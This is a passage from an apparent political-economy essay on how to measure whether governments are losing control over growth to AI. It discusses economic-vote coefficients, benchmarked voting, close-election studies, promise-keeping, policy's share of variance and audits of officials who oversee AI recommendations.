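The table extends the illustration to voters who discount growth by giving it 60 percent less weight, which reduces b from 0.6 to 0.24. "Lost" means that the government's influence on growth has fallen from 2 points to 0.5 and the standard deviation of growth has risen from 2 points to 5. The chance of defeat is calculated for an incumbent that expects 51 percent of the vote.

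| Government's control | Voters discount growth | Economic-vote coefficient | Chance of defeat | Clarity of responsibility index | Vote earned by governing well (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0.60 | 33 percent | Unchanged | 1.20 |
| Kept | Yes | 0.24 | 31 percent | Unchanged | 0.48 |
| Lost | No | 0.60 | 39 percent | Unchanged | 0.30 |
| Lost | Yes | 0.24 | 33 percent | Unchanged | 0.12 |

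The clarity index never changes, because it measures only how officeholders divide power among themselves. The coefficient shows whether voters discount growth, but not whether the government has kept its control. A government that has kept its control and faces voters who do not discount growth is as likely to be defeated as one that has lost its control and faces voters who do, even though governing well earns the first government ten times as many votes.

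If a government still has control over growth, voters who discount growth are making a harmful mistake. The government might encourage this mistake by blaming AI for unemployment that it could have reduced. Leverage would then fall because voters accepted an excuse, and a researcher who saw b decline might wrongly conclude that AI had made governments powerless. A decline in b could also result from something unrelated to AI, such as polarization, which seems to have weakened the link between growth and the vote in the United States.

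Where control really has fallen, discounting costs voters little, because they had almost no leverage over growth to lose.

### Measures that could tell them apart

Researchers who want to know whether a government has kept its control have to study what governments do, and not only how voters react.

Benchmarked voting is the easiest measure to add, because it needs only election results and growth figures from several countries. If AI causes a slump everywhere at once, benchmarking can show whether voters blame their own government for it, which makes it a better measure of discounting than b. But it removes only the shocks that countries share, so it cannot show whether the remaining differences between countries are due to policy.

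The effects of turnover come closer to measuring leverage. Researchers could repeat Marx and colleagues' comparison of close elections for separate periods and look at policies as well as results. If new governments changed taxes, spending and regulation as much as before, but jobs and wages responded less, that would suggest governments had less control over the economy. If policies stopped changing too, firms might be pressuring governments, or voters might have so much influence that every party had already adopted the policies voters wanted.

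This method also needs many close elections. If researchers split their sample into two equal periods, the estimated change between the periods has twice the standard error of the average effect in the whole sample. Marx and colleagues could barely detect some effects even in their whole sample, so they would probably miss a moderate decline. There are far more elections for US mayors, county boards and state legislatures, and local officials have clear powers over data centers, so a first test might be possible using those elections.

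Promise-keeping bears directly on control, and Schneider and Thomson found that governments in more open economies keep their promises less often. Their data mix promises to do something, such as pass a law, with promises to achieve something, such as a given level of unemployment. Separating the two could help show what governments had lost control of. If AI and global firms were taking control of economic outcomes, governments would keep passing the laws they promised but miss their targets more often. If firms were blocking the laws themselves, governments would break both kinds of promise. Politicians could distort the measure by making fewer or vaguer promises, so researchers would also have to track how many promises politicians make and how specific they are.

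The share of an outcome that policy explains is probably the nearest thing to what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure. In the illustration, suppose that half of all governments add one point to growth and half subtract one. Policy then contributes a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 4, so

share explained by policy = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 percent

After governments lose control, they add or subtract only a quarter of a point, while luck has a variance of 25, so their share of the total variance falls to about 0.2 percent. None of the standard measures changes nearly as much.

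The share is very hard to estimate for a real country, though it is easy to calculate in an invented example. Governments spend more and cut taxes when they see a recession coming. If they do this well, growth stays steady while policy varies, so policy seems to explain nothing, just as a good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature while the heating output varies. The share would also be close to zero if every government adopted the same excellent policy. Researchers therefore need cases where policy changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a court ruling or a very close election, and should measure how much a given policy change alters the outcome.

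Researchers could test whether government officials really make the decisions they are responsible for. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. One official may use AI to read 10,000 complaints and understand the public better, while another may approve whatever the system recommends. The piece suggests testing whether people who oversee AI flag the examples they should. For instance, an auditor could slip a plainly wrongful refusal into a batch of AI recommendations on disability benefits. If officials approved it, the minister in charge would have less control than voters supposed. A commenter adds that oversight can also fail when officials spot an error but fear liability for acting on it, or act too slowly, so an auditor should check what happens after someone raises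 an objection.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests looking at what gives citizens power in the first place. It argues that since industrialization, governments have depended on large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which made it hard to ignore them. It recommends asking who owns productive assets, how much the state relies on the work and taxes of many people, how hard it is for citizens to organize, and how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. Statisticians already publish some of the relevant figures, including the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. These figures might give early warning that a government could ignore its citizens without serious consequences, but they cannot show whether a government that still has to win votes is actually ignoring them.

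A benchmarked version of b and a record of promise-keeping would help separate the four situations in the table. The first would show whether voters were allowing for outside shocks, and the second would give a rough idea of whether governments could still keep their promises. Both measures would be slow to produce results. Specialists can judge many promises only at the end of a term, so a loss of control that began just after one election might not show up in the data until after the next.
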